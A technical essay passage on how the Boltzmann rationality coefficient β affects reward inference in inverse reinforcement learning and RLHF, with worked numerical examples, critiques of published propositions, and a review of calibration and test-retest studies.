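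Some plausible people do not meet the condition of Theorem 3.1. A person who follows the soft-value model may take a worse action more often than a better one. For example, the walker chose the square with ten cafés over the street with the one better café 79% of the time. A learner that assumes optimal Q-values infers that going to the square is better by 1.3 and recommends it. Choosing the wrong one of two standard likelihoods can therefore change which policy appears best, even though a wrong coefficient does not.

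Theorem 3.4 concerns a learner that assumes the soft-value model. The only error that preserves the ranking of policies is a wrong weight on entropy, which again corresponds to 1/β. Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the errors that preserve the optimal policies in this case.

Under Theorem 3.3, a learner that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error by either standard. Even a perfect demonstrator doesn't reveal the full ranking of policies. At each of the five points between the bakery and the library, either west is better, east is better or the two are equal, which allows at most 3⁵ = 243 patterns of optimal behaviour. Rewards can rank policies in infinitely many ways, so many different rankings share a pattern. The learner can also get the optimal policies wrong, because a single mistake by the person gives it the wrong set of optimal actions. The 2024 version adds an exception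 that the original theorem missed: with a single state and two actions, the optimal action does determine the ranking.

These theorems justify using the Boltzmann rule instead of assuming perfect choices, even when β is unknown. They don't cover other mistakes in the model, such as a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment, which can change which policies look best. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which treating a short-sighted person as Boltzmann-rational leads to poor inferences. Even for β, the guarantee depends on conditions that many practical methods don't meet.

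### If the reward cannot change size

A learner with the wrong β̂ can recover a rescaled version of the true reward only if that version is among the rewards it can choose from. Some methods fix the reward's scale in advance, for instance by requiring the squares of its weights to sum to 1. Others compare a short list of candidate rewards with fixed values.

Suppose a woman with β = 1 chooses between a short route and a long one on ten mornings, and takes the short one nine times. The learner considers two hypotheses. Under the first, which is true, the short route is worth 3 more to her than the long one. Under the second, it is worth only 0.5 more. For a gap g, the log-likelihood of her choices is

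9 log(1 / (1 + exp(−β̂g))) + log(1 / (1 + exp(β̂g)))

The two hypotheses score as follows, with a higher number meaning a better fit:

| β̂ | Gap of 3 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.49 | −5.24 |
| 5 | −15.0 | −3.29 |

Starting from an even prior, the learner with β̂ = 1 favours the true gap by about 6 to 1, while the learner with β̂ = 5 favours the small gap by about 120,000 to 1. Her one morning on the long route reverses the conclusion because, under the model with β̂ = 5, a person with a gap of 3 takes that route only about once in three million mornings.

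More data would not help, because she goes on taking the long route about 5% of the time, and each such morning counts heavily against the true hypothesis. If the learner could choose any gap, it would settle on 3/5 = 0.6, which is wrong only in scale. Since it has to choose between 3 and 0.5, it picks 0.5, which is closer to 0.6.

In this example the learner still infers correctly which route she prefers. But when a reward has several parts, fixing its overall size can also distort the balance between them, and the learner may then recommend the wrong action. Suppose a walker with β = 1 values each unit of shortness at 0.8 and each unit of quiet at 0.6. The learner observes an unlimited number of her choices, half between routes that differ only by one unit of shortness and half between routes that differ only by one unit of quiet. She picks the shorter route in 69% of the first half and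 the quieter route in 65% of the second.

With β̂ = 5 and no limit on the size of the weights, the learner infers 0.16 for shortness and 0.12 for quiet, which have the right ratio. Now suppose that the squares of the weights must sum to 1, as those of the true weights do. At β̂ = 5, the true weights would predict that she picks the shorter route 98% of the time and the quieter one 95% of the time, which is a poor fit to her actual rates of 69% and 65%. The best fit is roughly 0.99 for shortness and 0.17 for quiet. It predicts her choices about quiet fairly well, at 70%, but her choices about shortness badly, at 99%.

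If the walker took a route one unit shorter and two units noisier, her reward would fall by 0.4, but the learner predicts that it would rise by about 0.65. With β̂ = 0.2, the best-fitting weights under the same limit are 0.79 and 0.61, very close to the true ones. So in this example, a coefficient five times too high leads to a wrong recommendation, while one five times too low does almost no harm.

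Skalse and Abate write that restricting the set of possible rewards leaves their results "largely unaffected". This is reasonable for the restrictions they have in mind, such as requiring rewards to be linear in some features of the state. If such a set contains a reward, it also contains every positive multiple of it, so the learner can still rescale the reward. A limit on the size of rewards can exclude the multiple the learner needs to compensate for a wrong coefficient.

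It also breaks one of the theorem's requirements, that the learner's model can produce whatever behaviour the person shows. If the two options are exactly one unit apart in every candidate reward, a person with β = 1 picks the first option either 73.1% or 26.9% of the time, but a learner with β̂ = 5 allows only for 99.3% or 0.7%. This example contradicts Skalse and Abate's assertion, in the proof in their longer paper, that the requirement carries over to any restricted set of rewards.

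A prior on the size of the reward has a milder effect, provided it gives every size some probability. Suppose a learner has β̂ = 0.5 and a normal prior on the gap, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If someone picks the same option 9 times out of 10, the gap that best fits the choices alone is 4.4, but the prior lowers the most probable gap to 1.2. If they pick it 900 times out of 1,000, the most probable gap is 4.2. The prior matters most when data are scarce, and the size of its effect depends on β̂, because β̂ determines how large a gap best fits the choices.

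If the limit only serves to put rewards on a common scale, the learner can infer the reward without the limit and then rescale the result. In the two-weight example, dividing 0.16 and 0.12 by 0.2 recovers 0.8 and 0.6.

### If the person is more reliable in some situations

Theorem 3.2 allows β to depend on the reward function as a whole, so a person may be careful throughout a high-stakes task and careless throughout a low-stakes one. In each task, the learner recovers the true reward multiplied by a single number. The theorem doesn't cover a person whose β changes between situations within a task, because different parts of the reward are then scaled by different factors.

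Suppose a woman chooses her tea at home, without hurry, and her train on a crowded platform. One tea is worth 0.5 more to her than the other, and she chooses between them with β = 4. One train is worth 2 more than the other, but the rush lowers her β to 0.5. A learner that assumes β̂ = 1 in both situations reads her choices like this:

| Choice | True gap | True β | Better option chosen | Gap inferred with β̂ = 1 |
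|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.5 | 4 | 88.1% | 2 |
| Train | 2 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 1 |

The train matters four times as much to her as the tea, but the learner infers that it matters half as much. No other single value of β̂ would correct this, because changing β̂ scales both inferred gaps by the same factor.

Whether this does any harm depends on the decision. An assistant that can arrange both the better tea and the better train will do so, because it has the direction of each preference right. Theorem 3.1 covers this case because the better option is the likelier one in both situations, so the optimal policy stays the same. But if the assistant has to choose between a trip with the better tea and the worse train and a trip with the worse tea and the better train, it picks the first, expecting a gain of 1, and she loses 1.5.

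The same problem arises when a learner pools the choices of several people and assigns them all the same coefficient. The learner attributes stronger preferences to whoever chooses more consistently, although that person may only have had more time or practice.

A separate β for each situation would solve the problem if the learner knew the values. It cannot infer them from these choices alone, because the choices in each situation reveal only the product of β and the gap. A product of 2 could come from a β of 4 and a gap of 0.5, or from a β of 0.5 and a gap of 4.

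### If the reward has to justify a cost

Decisions often require weighing an inferred reward against something whose value is already known, such as money, energy or another person's time. The reward must then be expressed in the same unit as the known quantity, so its scale matters.

Let one option be worth 1 more to a woman than another, in the units of the known cost, and let her β be 1. A robot could bring her the better option instead of the worse one at an extra cost of 0.5. It should do so, for a net gain of 0.5. What it does depends on β̂:

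| β̂ | Inferred gap | Inferred gap minus the cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Bring it |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Bring it |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | Don't bring it |

The robot makes the wrong decision whenever the cost lies between the true gap and the inferred one. With β̂ = 5, it refuses to pay between 0.2 and 1 for something worth 1. With β̂ = 0.5, it is willing to pay between 1 and 2 for the same thing. Even unlimited data would not narrow either range.

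The theorems don't cover this loss because the ranking of policies under the inferred reward alone doesn't depend on the reward's size. Neither does the distance between rewards that Skalse and Abate (2024) use in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They remove the effects of potential shaping and redistribution from both rewards, scale each to length 1 and halve the distance between the results. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Any wrong β̂ therefore leads to an error of exactly 0 by this measure, but only because the scaling removes differences in size.

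Ignoring the size of rewards when comparing them makes sense if the learner will optimise only the inferred reward. Doubling a reward doesn't change the optimal behaviour, but an ordinary distance would put the original and doubled rewards far apart. It would also put a very small reward close to its negative, even though optimising them leads to opposite behaviour. However, if a penalty is subtracted from the reward, doubling the reward alone can change which action is best.

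Skalse and Abate (2023) point out that whether two rewards count as equivalent should depend on what will be computed from them. If the learner may have to weigh the reward against any known penalty, two rewards are equivalent only when they differ by potential shaping and redistribution, without any change of scale. These are exactly the changes that do not affect Boltzmann-rational behaviour. A lemma in the paper's appendix then implies that the Boltzmann rule tolerates no error under this standard, including a slightly wrong β̂.

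It helps if the demonstrations involve a known penalty. Suppose the woman picks the better option 73.1% of the time when neither option carries a penalty, and 62.2% of the time when the better one carries a penalty of 0.5. A learner with β̂ = 5 infers a gap of 0.2 from the first figure and 0.6 from the second. These estimates contradict each other, so something in the model is wrong. If the learner treats both β and the gap as unknown, the log-odds of the two figures give the equations β × gap = 1 and β × (gap − 0.5) = 0.5. The only solution is β = 1 and a gap of 1.

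### If there are only a few choices

The theorems describe what a learner infers from unlimited data. Skalse and Abate assume that learners behave similarly when the data are finite but plentiful, and leave a rigorous treatment to future work. With little data, β̂ also determines how strongly each choice affects the learner's estimate of the reward, so a wrong value can mislead even when the learner compares rewards of the right scale.

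Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses, that a woman values option A one unit more than option B or one unit less. She picks A three times and B twice. Each choice of A multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by exp(β̂), and each choice of B divides them by the same factor. The two choices of B cancel two of the choices of A, which leaves the evidence of a single choice of A. If the learner starts with even odds, the probability that she prefers A becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−β̂)), which is 62% for β̂ = 0.5 and 99.3% for β̂ = 5.

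Three choices against two are thin evidence, yet the learner becomes 99.3% confident because Bayes' rule only compares the two hypotheses with each other. At β̂ = 5, both predict almost perfectly consistent choices. Even under the better hypothesis, the probability of exactly three choices of A and two of B is about 0.04%. The data are much stronger evidence against the assumed coefficient than in favour of either preference, but a learner with a fixed β̂ cannot draw that conclusion.

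If her true β is 0.5, she will pick the option she likes less at least three times out of five in 28% of such experiments. The learner with β̂ = 5 then ends up at least 99.3% sure of the wrong preference. With 101 choices, the majority is wrong only about 0.6% of the time. In this example, the learner would eventually find the right preference with unlimited data, but we can't tell from its stated confidence how much data it needs.

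A coefficient that is too low makes the learner underconfident instead. For a woman with β = 5, one choice would justify 99.3% confidence. A learner with β̂ = 0.5 needs to see her choose the same option ten times in a row to become equally confident. A low β̂ never changes which of these two hypotheses the learner favors, so the learner mainly loses time. Ghosal and colleagues compared overestimates and underestimates of β in experiments with richer sets of rewards.

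Some preferences are hard to infer from limited data even when the coefficient is right, because some differences in reward barely affect behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous demonstrator model can guarantee a good inference if the observed policy differs slightly from the true one, as it will when the learner estimates it from a sample. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 0.02 between two options, a demonstrator picks the better one 50.5% of the time. If the ranking were reversed with the same gap, the demonstrator would pick the same option 49.5% of the time. It takes about 40,000 choices for 50.5% to lie two standard errors from an even split. After 100 choices, the majority favours the wrong option 42% of the time.

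Fixing the overall size of the reward doesn't avoid this, because potential shaping can bring a tiny reward up to any required size without changing any decision.

The theorem applies to a learner that reports one best-fitting reward. A learner that reports a posterior can show that the two hypotheses are nearly tied, provided β̂ is about right. If the woman picks one option 52 times and the other 48 times, a learner comparing reward gaps of 0.02 and −0.02 assigns a probability of 52% to her preferring the first option when β̂ = 1, and 98% when β̂ = 50.

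## Choosing the coefficient: default, calibrated or inferred

Most learners use a coefficient that nobody measured. Ghosal and colleagues report that many researchers leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting β̂ to 1, while others pick a fixed value, often by rule of thumb, and use it for every kind of feedback. Christiano and colleagues left β out in 2017 when they learned rewards from people's comparisons. Bajgar and colleagues observe that most Bayesian IRL methods also need the designer to specify β. In their main experiments, they could give the learner the β that had generated the demonstrations because the demonstrators were programs.

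A default of β = 1 has no fixed meaning because β depends on the units of the reward. With this default, the model predicts that a person will pass up a saving of one pound 27% of the time if the reward is measured in pounds, but practically never if it is measured in pence.

### Tests with simulated people

Ghosal and colleagues tested the default in 10-by-10 grids. Each tile had one of four colours, and a reward function gave each colour a number. The learner compared 1,000 candidate rewards, scaled so that the squares of their four numbers summed to 1. This prevented the learner from making up for a wrong β̂ by rescaling the reward. A simulated Boltzmann-rational person gave the learner five demonstrations, five comparisons or five presses of a stop button.

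The researchers compared a learner that assumed β̂ = 1 with one that knew the true β and one that had fitted β̂ beforehand from five responses to each of four known rewards. They measured the regret from acting on the average reward under the posterior, on a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than random moves. When the person was very unreliable, so that β̂ = 1 was an overestimate, the default learner had significantly higher regret than the fitted one. The fitted learner did about as well as the one that knew β. When β̂ = 1 was an underestimate, using it did little harm.

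An underestimate did increase the squared error between the inferred and true rewards. Ghosal and colleagues explain this by pointing out that adding a constant to a reward can leave behaviour unchanged. The averaging may also contribute, because a low β̂ leaves the posterior spread over many rewards of length 1, and the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1. The average can then point in the right direction, and so lead to the right behaviour, but be too short.

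Bajgar and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry with a learner whose normal prior gave it more freedom over the size of the reward. They chose four coefficients that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal in gridworlds, and trained learners that assumed each coefficient on demonstrators of each type. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a slightly less reliable demonstrator than the true one. With more demonstrations, the coefficient explained more of the variation in the results, and slightly underestimating it still appeared better than overestimating it.

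They measured the gap between the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner gave to the truly optimal action. This gap doesn't measure how much reward the learner would lose, since a learner can give the best action too little probability and still rank it first.

### Why a low guess is not always safe

Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when no good estimate of β is available. They support this advice with simulations and three propositions, but they claim more than the propositions prove.

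According to Proposition 1, if a person chooses perfectly, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β̂ the learner uses, even if β̂ underestimates the person's rationality. But the printed proof maximises only the numerator of the Boltzmann rule, exp(β̂ × the value of the chosen option), and drops the sum in the denominator, which also changes with the reward.

Suppose three cafés are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to a woman, and she picks the best. Under a rival hypothesis, they are worth 1, 0 and 0. With β̂ = 1, her choice has a probability of 44% under the true reward and 58% under the rival. Her choice is more probable under the rival at every finite β̂ above zero, because the first café has less competition when the second is worthless. After ten such visits, the learner favours the rival by about 15 to 1. The proposition still fails if both rewards are scaled to length 1, as in the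 gridworlds.

The rival reward in this example still gives the best café the highest value. Suppose instead that the true values are 1, 0.9 and 0.9, and the rival values are 0.9, 1 and 0. The woman still always picks the first café. With β̂ = 1, each visit has a probability of 35.6% under the true reward and 39.8% under the rival, so after 50 visits the learner favours the rival by about 270 to 1 and wrongly concludes that the second café is the best. It makes the same mistake at any β̂ between 0 and about 3.3. A learner free to consider any reward would avoid the mistake, but one that compares a short list of rewards may not.

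Only a weaker guarantee remains from Proposition 1. With n options, a perfect choice has a probability of at least 1/n under the true reward at every β̂. A low coefficient therefore never rules out the true reward after a single choice, as a high coefficient can when that choice is a mistake.

The learner's confidence can fall as β̂ rises, although Proposition 2 states that it grows. The proof compares only β̂ = 0, where the posterior equals the prior, with the limit as β̂ goes to infinity. Suppose a woman takes the shorter of two routes once, and the learner considers two hypotheses about the gap in its favour, 3 and 0.5. From an even prior, the probability of the larger gap is 50% at β̂ = 0, 60% at β̂ = 1 and 50.2% at β̂ = 10. It falls between β̂ = 1 and β̂ = 10 because at β̂ = 10 both hypotheses predict the shorter route almost with certainty. With an even prior, however, the learner is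 never less confident than at β̂ = 0.

According to Proposition 3, the likelihood of the true reward "decreases exponentially" with β̂ after a suboptimal choice. The proof establishes only an upper bound of exp(−β̂ × the reward lost by the mistake), and the likelihood can rise at first while staying below that bound. If the cafés are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 and the woman picks the second, her choice has a probability of 33% at β̂ = 0, 42% at β̂ = 2, 27% at β̂ = 10 and 0.7% at β̂ = 50. A moderate coefficient therefore explains a small mistake better than a very low coefficient does. For a large mistake, such as picking the worthless café, the upper bound is already about 1 in 22,000 at β̂ = 10.

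The mathematics is therefore a good reason to avoid grossly overestimating the coefficient when people make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, but not a general reason to prefer the lower of two moderate values. The support for that preference comes from the simulations in small gridworlds.

### Choosing what to ask

Some learners choose their own questions, commonly by picking the one with the highest expected information gain, meaning the largest expected fall in the entropy of the posterior. β̂ then affects both which question the learner asks and how it interprets the answer.

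Imagine that a learner wants to know whether option A is worth one unit more than option B or one unit less, and starts with even odds. It can ask people of different reliability:

| β | Chance of a correct answer | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 bits |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.16 bits |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.999 bits |

One answer from a source with β = 10 gives more information than 500 answers from a source with β = 0.1. A learner that assumes β̂ = 1 for both sources calculates an expected 0.16 bits per answer from each, so this estimate gives no basis for preferring the more reliable one.

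Ghosal and colleagues simulated such a case with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for the stop button and 10 for comparisons. They supplied the correct coefficients for choosing questions, for interpreting answers, for both or for neither, and used a default of 1 wherever they did not supply them. Using the correct values to choose questions mattered most, because the default made comparisons look less reliable than they were. Using the correct values to interpret answers became more important when they set the default to 10 and the true coefficients to 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for the stop button. With that default, the learner still mostly asked for demonstrations, the most reliable kind of feedback, but trusted them far too much.

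The best type of feedback to request depends on β, even when the same β applies to every type. In the gridworlds, demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low. Ghosal and colleagues explain the change with a toy problem in which a few options reveal a lot about the reward and many reveal little. A noisy demonstrator with a free choice will usually pick an option that reveals little. A comparison can be limited to two revealing options, though it may ask about something that doesn't matter to the person. This result casts doubt on the common practice of collecting demonstrations first and refining the reward with comparisons later.

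A learner can sometimes learn more from the less reliable of two teachers. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, prove that with known, positive and finite coefficients, a learner that asks enough random questions recovers the true reward, including its size. They point out that the learner infers the size from the teachers' mistakes. Suppose the learner has to decide whether the reward gap between two options is 1 or 2. A teacher with β = 10 picks the better option practically every time in both cases. A teacher with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so the learner can use this teacher's answers to tell which gap is correct.

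### Measuring β with a known reward

The most direct way to find β is to ask a person to pursue a reward that the learner already knows, called a calibration reward. The procedure has five steps:

1. Explain the calibration reward, for example by showing how many points each outcome earns. Use the same task and controls as for the real feedback, and let the person practise.
2. Record the person's choices, using the same kind of feedback that the learner will later interpret.
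3. Compute the value of every option in each choice under the known reward.
4. Find the β̂ that gives the recorded choices the highest probability.
5. Test this β̂ on choices made under a different known reward.

For separate choices with rewards r, step 4 maximises

Σ_i [β r(c_i) − log Σ_c exp(β r(c))]

Here c_i is the option chosen on occasion i, and the inner sum runs over the options available on that occasion. At the maximum, the total reward the model predicts equals the total the person earned. For demonstrations with optimal Q-values, those values replace r. Soft values depend on β, so the learner must recompute them for every β it tries.

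As a worked case, let a woman choose ten times between two options with a known gap of 1, and let her pick the better one eight times. The model has to predict a rate of 80%, which gives

β̂ = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The standard error is 1 / (gap × √(n p (1 − p))) = 1 / √(10 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.79. The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, runs from about −0.2 to 2.9. It includes 0, the value for random choice, and someone choosing by coin toss would get at least eight right 5.5% of the time. Narrowing the interval to ±0.5 takes about 96 choices, and ±0.2 takes about 600.

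Small samples can also make the estimate too high, which is the harmful direction. A woman who is right 80% of the time will get ten out of ten choices right about 11% of the time, and a perfect score makes the best-fitting β̂ infinite. One remedy is to add an imaginary right choice and an imaginary wrong one before fitting, which acts as a mild prior. Ten right out of ten then gives a β̂ of ln 11, or about 2.4, and eight out of ten gives ln 3, or about 1.1.

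The difficulty of the questions also affects precision. A choice gives the most information about β when the person is right about 92% of the time, which for β = 1.39 means a gap of about 1.7. The same precision would take about 90 times as many choices with a gap of 0.1, where she is nearly guessing, and about nine times as many with a gap of 5, where she almost never errs. Since nobody knows β in advance, it makes sense to include a range of gaps.

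Ghosal and colleagues tried calibration with seven people aged 21 to 58, in the same kind of grid as their simulations. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, with the points for each colour shown on the screen. To make the demonstrations hard, the researchers had participants steer with arrow keys at six steps per second, and the figure kept moving in its last direction whenever they didn't press a key. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

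The researchers fitted β̂ to each participant's responses under four rewards and treated the fifth as unknown, repeating this for every reward, for a total of 35 trials. Compared with β̂ = 1, the fitted coefficient gave better results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for a learner that chose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

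The direction of these results is believable, but the p-values may overstate the evidence because each person contributed five trials, which are not independent. Participants also worked towards points on a screen in every trial, so the study doesn't show that a β measured with an assigned reward still holds when people pursue their own goals. They may care more about those goals and make more effort, or find them harder to rank than a list of points. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a researcher can "incept" a reward into someone's head, and they leave methods without an explicit calibration reward to future work.

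### Inferring β together with the reward

If the reward is unknown, eight right choices out of ten show only that β times the reward gap is about 1.39. The previous chapter's rescaling argument implies that more choices cannot separate β from the gap. The learner needs another assumption to do that, and each available one has a drawback.

One option is to fix the size of the reward by convention and infer β. For example, a walker might have β = 1 and weights of 0.8 for shortness and 0.6 for quiet. The walker's choices reveal only the product of β and each weight, here 0.8 and 0.6. If the convention is that the squared weights sum to 1, then β = √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1. Products of 4 and 3 would give the same weights but a β of 5. Inferring β this way avoids the distorted weights that can result from fixing both β̂ and the size of the reward. However, β then combines reliability with strength of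 preference. Someone who cares twice as much and is half as reliable gets the same β, so β does not measure reliability alone.

A prior over the size of the reward can permanently influence the estimate of β, even though it looks less arbitrary. Suppose β is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and the prior on the reward gap between two options is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unlimited choices between the options would determine only the product of β and the gap. If that product is 2, the gap is 2 when β = 1 and 0.5 when β = 4. Smaller gaps are more likely under the prior, and the probability of β = 4 settles at 62%, which further choices between the same two options cannot change.

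Choices between many different pairs do help to estimate β if the gaps really follow the prior. The products of β and the gaps then have a standard deviation of β, so a standard deviation of about 4 suggests a β of 4. Bajgar and colleagues suggest inferring β along with the Q-values in future work. Their normal prior on the reward of every state would provide this kind of information, but the estimate would be only as accurate as the assumed spread of the rewards.

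When people share a reward, we can infer their relative rationality coefficients from their behaviour. If the product of the coefficient and the reward's scale is 2 for one person and 1 for another, the first person's coefficient is twice as large. The reward's scale remains unknown, but it doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

Even when people share a reward, a learner may not be able to recover it if their reliability also varies with the situation. The woman in the earlier example gains 0.5 from choosing the better tea and 2 from choosing the better train. Her β is 4 at home and 0.5 on the crowded platform, so β times the reward gap is 2 for tea and 1 for trains. Suppose her brother has the same reward but a β of 2 at home and 1 on the platform, which gives products of 1 and 2. A learner could explain both people's choices equally well with a reward gap of 1 for both tea and trains,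 if her coefficients were 2 and 1 and his were 1 and 2. Without some limit on how β may vary, observing more people doesn't reveal how much tea matters relative to trains.

### Letting the coefficient vary

Several researchers nevertheless let reliability vary and supply the missing information in different ways. ILEED, the method in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev et al., 2022), estimates each demonstrator's skill in each state while also learning a good policy. It gives each demonstrator and each state a list of numbers and computes expertise from the similarity between the two lists (Lerner, 2024, *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*). This restricts how expertise can vary, because a demonstrator has similar expertise in states with similar lists.

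ILEED outperformed other imitation methods in gridworlds, robotic manipulation and chess endgames. It learns a policy rather than a reward, so it does not have to separate the effect of β from the size of a gap. Beliaev and colleagues report accurate estimates of expertise but had not yet examined how these estimates relate to true expertise that varies between states.

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on both the teacher and the question. For instance, one teacher may judge chess openings well and endgames badly. The learner can't see these coefficients, so it has to find out which teacher to ask each question.

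*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) simplifies the problem by giving each teacher one β per category of question. Its method chooses the question and the teacher together, and focuses on the case where every β is known, so someone would have to measure them first. The worked case needed 96 choices for a margin of ±0.5. At that rate, ten teachers and five categories would require 4,800 calibration choices.

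Lerner makes β a function of the state and assumes that several people share a reward. Both β and the reward are weighted sums of the state's features, and each person has their own weights for β. Lerner acknowledges that with only one person, the weights that describe the reward can't be distinguished from those that describe the suboptimality. In a toy gridworld, the method recovered both sets of weights from simulated behaviour. Lerner also planned to test it on data from 88 people playing a cooperative cooking game, but did not manage to.

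The formula also fails to model carelessness. In Lerner's model, β multiplies the reward received in each state, and the probability of a route grows exponentially with the sum. A person with a constant β and a different reward would behave in exactly the same way. If β is zero on the crowded platform, the model predicts that the traveller ignores any negative reward received there but still chooses her train well if the consequences come later. A model of someone who chooses poorly on the platform has to multiply the Q-values of the actions available there by β.

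#### A coefficient for each answer

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers from these choices, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every recorded choice its own β. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as a tendency to throw good money after bad. The coefficient is then

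β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

In the larger of their two experiments, k was 30 and the threshold θ was 0.4. With these values, β drops sharply near the threshold, from 0.95 for a choice with D = 0.3 to 0.05 for one with D = 0.5.

Horter and colleagues built their training data from questions designed to provoke such biases, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The larger data set covered 29 types of bias. The figures below are the shares of its test questions that a model answered correctly:

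| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None on these data | 42.4% |
| Same β for every choice (β = 1) | 1.8% |
| β set by the judge for each choice | 67.6% |

Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as 1, because changing a fixed β rescales the inferred reward gap without changing which answer it favours. If one choice favours the correct answer and three favour the biased one, a learner with any fixed β infers a gap of ln 3 / β in favour of the biased answer. With coefficients of 0.95 for the correct choice and 0.05 for each biased one, the best-fitting gap is about 2.6 in favour of the correct answer. The learner favours the correct answer whenever the β for the correct choice is more than three times the β for the biased choices.

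The same reasoning explains why β has to depend on the answer. On a smaller set of 205 questions, Horter and colleagues made β depend only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias. Accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β, compared with 54.6% when β depended only on the chosen answer. A β that depends only on the question is the same for every choice on that question, so the model still favours the majority answer. The test set had only 21 questions, but the difference is large and follows from the arithmetic.

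A β that depends on the answer is not a rationality coefficient in the usual sense, because it isn't a property of the person before the choice. If the correct answer is worth one unit more than the biased one, the two coefficients above give the correct answer a 72% chance of being chosen and the biased answer a 49% chance. These add up to more than 100%, so the formula can be used to weight data but is not a model of how people choose.

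The weights also depend on the judge's assessment of which answers are right. Across bias types, the gain in accuracy correlated strongly with the judge's accuracy (rank correlation 0.84). The gain over a fixed β exceeded 80 percentage points where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but was at most one point where it was right less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues used examples with known correct answers to choose k and θ, although they say their system needed no privileged information about the biases. In the larger experiment they also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where it was systematically wrong.

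## Checking whether one coefficient fits a person

Calibration measures β for one person doing one task on one day. A learner that keeps using that value assumes β is a lasting property of the person. Psychologists and economists have fitted the same coefficient to many people's choices, sometimes week after week, and their results show how far that assumption holds.

### The same coefficient under other names

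Psychologists call the Boltzmann rule softmax and β the inverse temperature. They can rarely observe what an option is worth to someone, so they fit β together with a formula for value. For choices between money now and more money later, the formula includes a discount rate, which describes how quickly a payment loses value as the wait grows. For tasks in which people learn by trial and error which options bring rewards, it includes a learning rate, which describes how far each outcome shifts a person's estimate of an option's value. Some models leave out β and multiply the rewards by a "reward sensitivity" instead. The two versions predict the same choices if all the estimates start at zero.

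Economists write the coefficient as λ. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995), McKelvey and Palfrey applied it to games, where an option's value depends on what the other players do. Each player chooses noisily and expects the others to do the same. As the noise shrinks to zero, the predicted behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to various experiments by maximum likelihood. Like β, λ is comparable across games only if the payoffs share a unit. A low λ is also ambiguous, because a player who misjudges her opponent can look just like one who chooses carelessly.

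A good fit to one set of choices is weak evidence for the Boltzmann rule. With two options, any rate of correct choices between 50% and 100% matches some positive β, so a rate in that range can't contradict the rule. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that the general form of McKelvey and Palfrey's model can fit any behaviour in any normal-form game, even under strong restrictions on the errors. The Boltzmann form is more specific, but we can test it only by checking whether the same β predicts a person's choices in several problems.

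### Differences between people and between weeks

Researchers often report stability as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of a measurement's variance that comes from lasting differences between people. At an ICC of 0.9, the standard deviation of one person's results across sessions is about a third of the standard deviation of different people's averages. At 0.5, the two are equal.

The most thorough evidence comes from Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*. They gave 90 people seven online tasks every week for 12 weeks. The ICC of β was about 0.9 for choices between lottery tickets and for choices between money now and money later. In a task with two slot machines, the weight people put on the difference between the machines' estimated values, which plays the role of β, had an ICC of only 0.49. The lottery analysis excluded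 people who almost always took the safer ticket, whose choices contain little information about β.

The high figures depend partly on the fitting method. Schurr and colleagues assumed that each person's weekly values cluster around a personal average, which pulls the weekly estimates towards that average. When they dropped this assumption, the ICC of every parameter fell, in most cases to below 0.5. They also simulated people whose parameters never changed and, with the original method, correctly estimated these people to be almost perfectly stable. An ICC of 0.49 therefore probably reflects real change. But the simulation doesn't show that an ICC of 0.9 is accurate, since the same pull towards the average could hide modest changes in β.

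Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, tested people twice, five weeks apart. In one task, 69 people learned which of two pictures paid better. In the other, 47 people did the same with two shapes, but the better shape changed from time to time. The researchers also simulated 100 people with fixed parameters. For one of their two best-fitting models, β correlated between the two sessions as follows:

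| Task | Fitting method | Real people | Simulated people with fixed β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Maximum likelihood | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Pictures | Hierarchical Bayesian | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Shapes | Maximum likelihood | about 0.01 | 0.76 |
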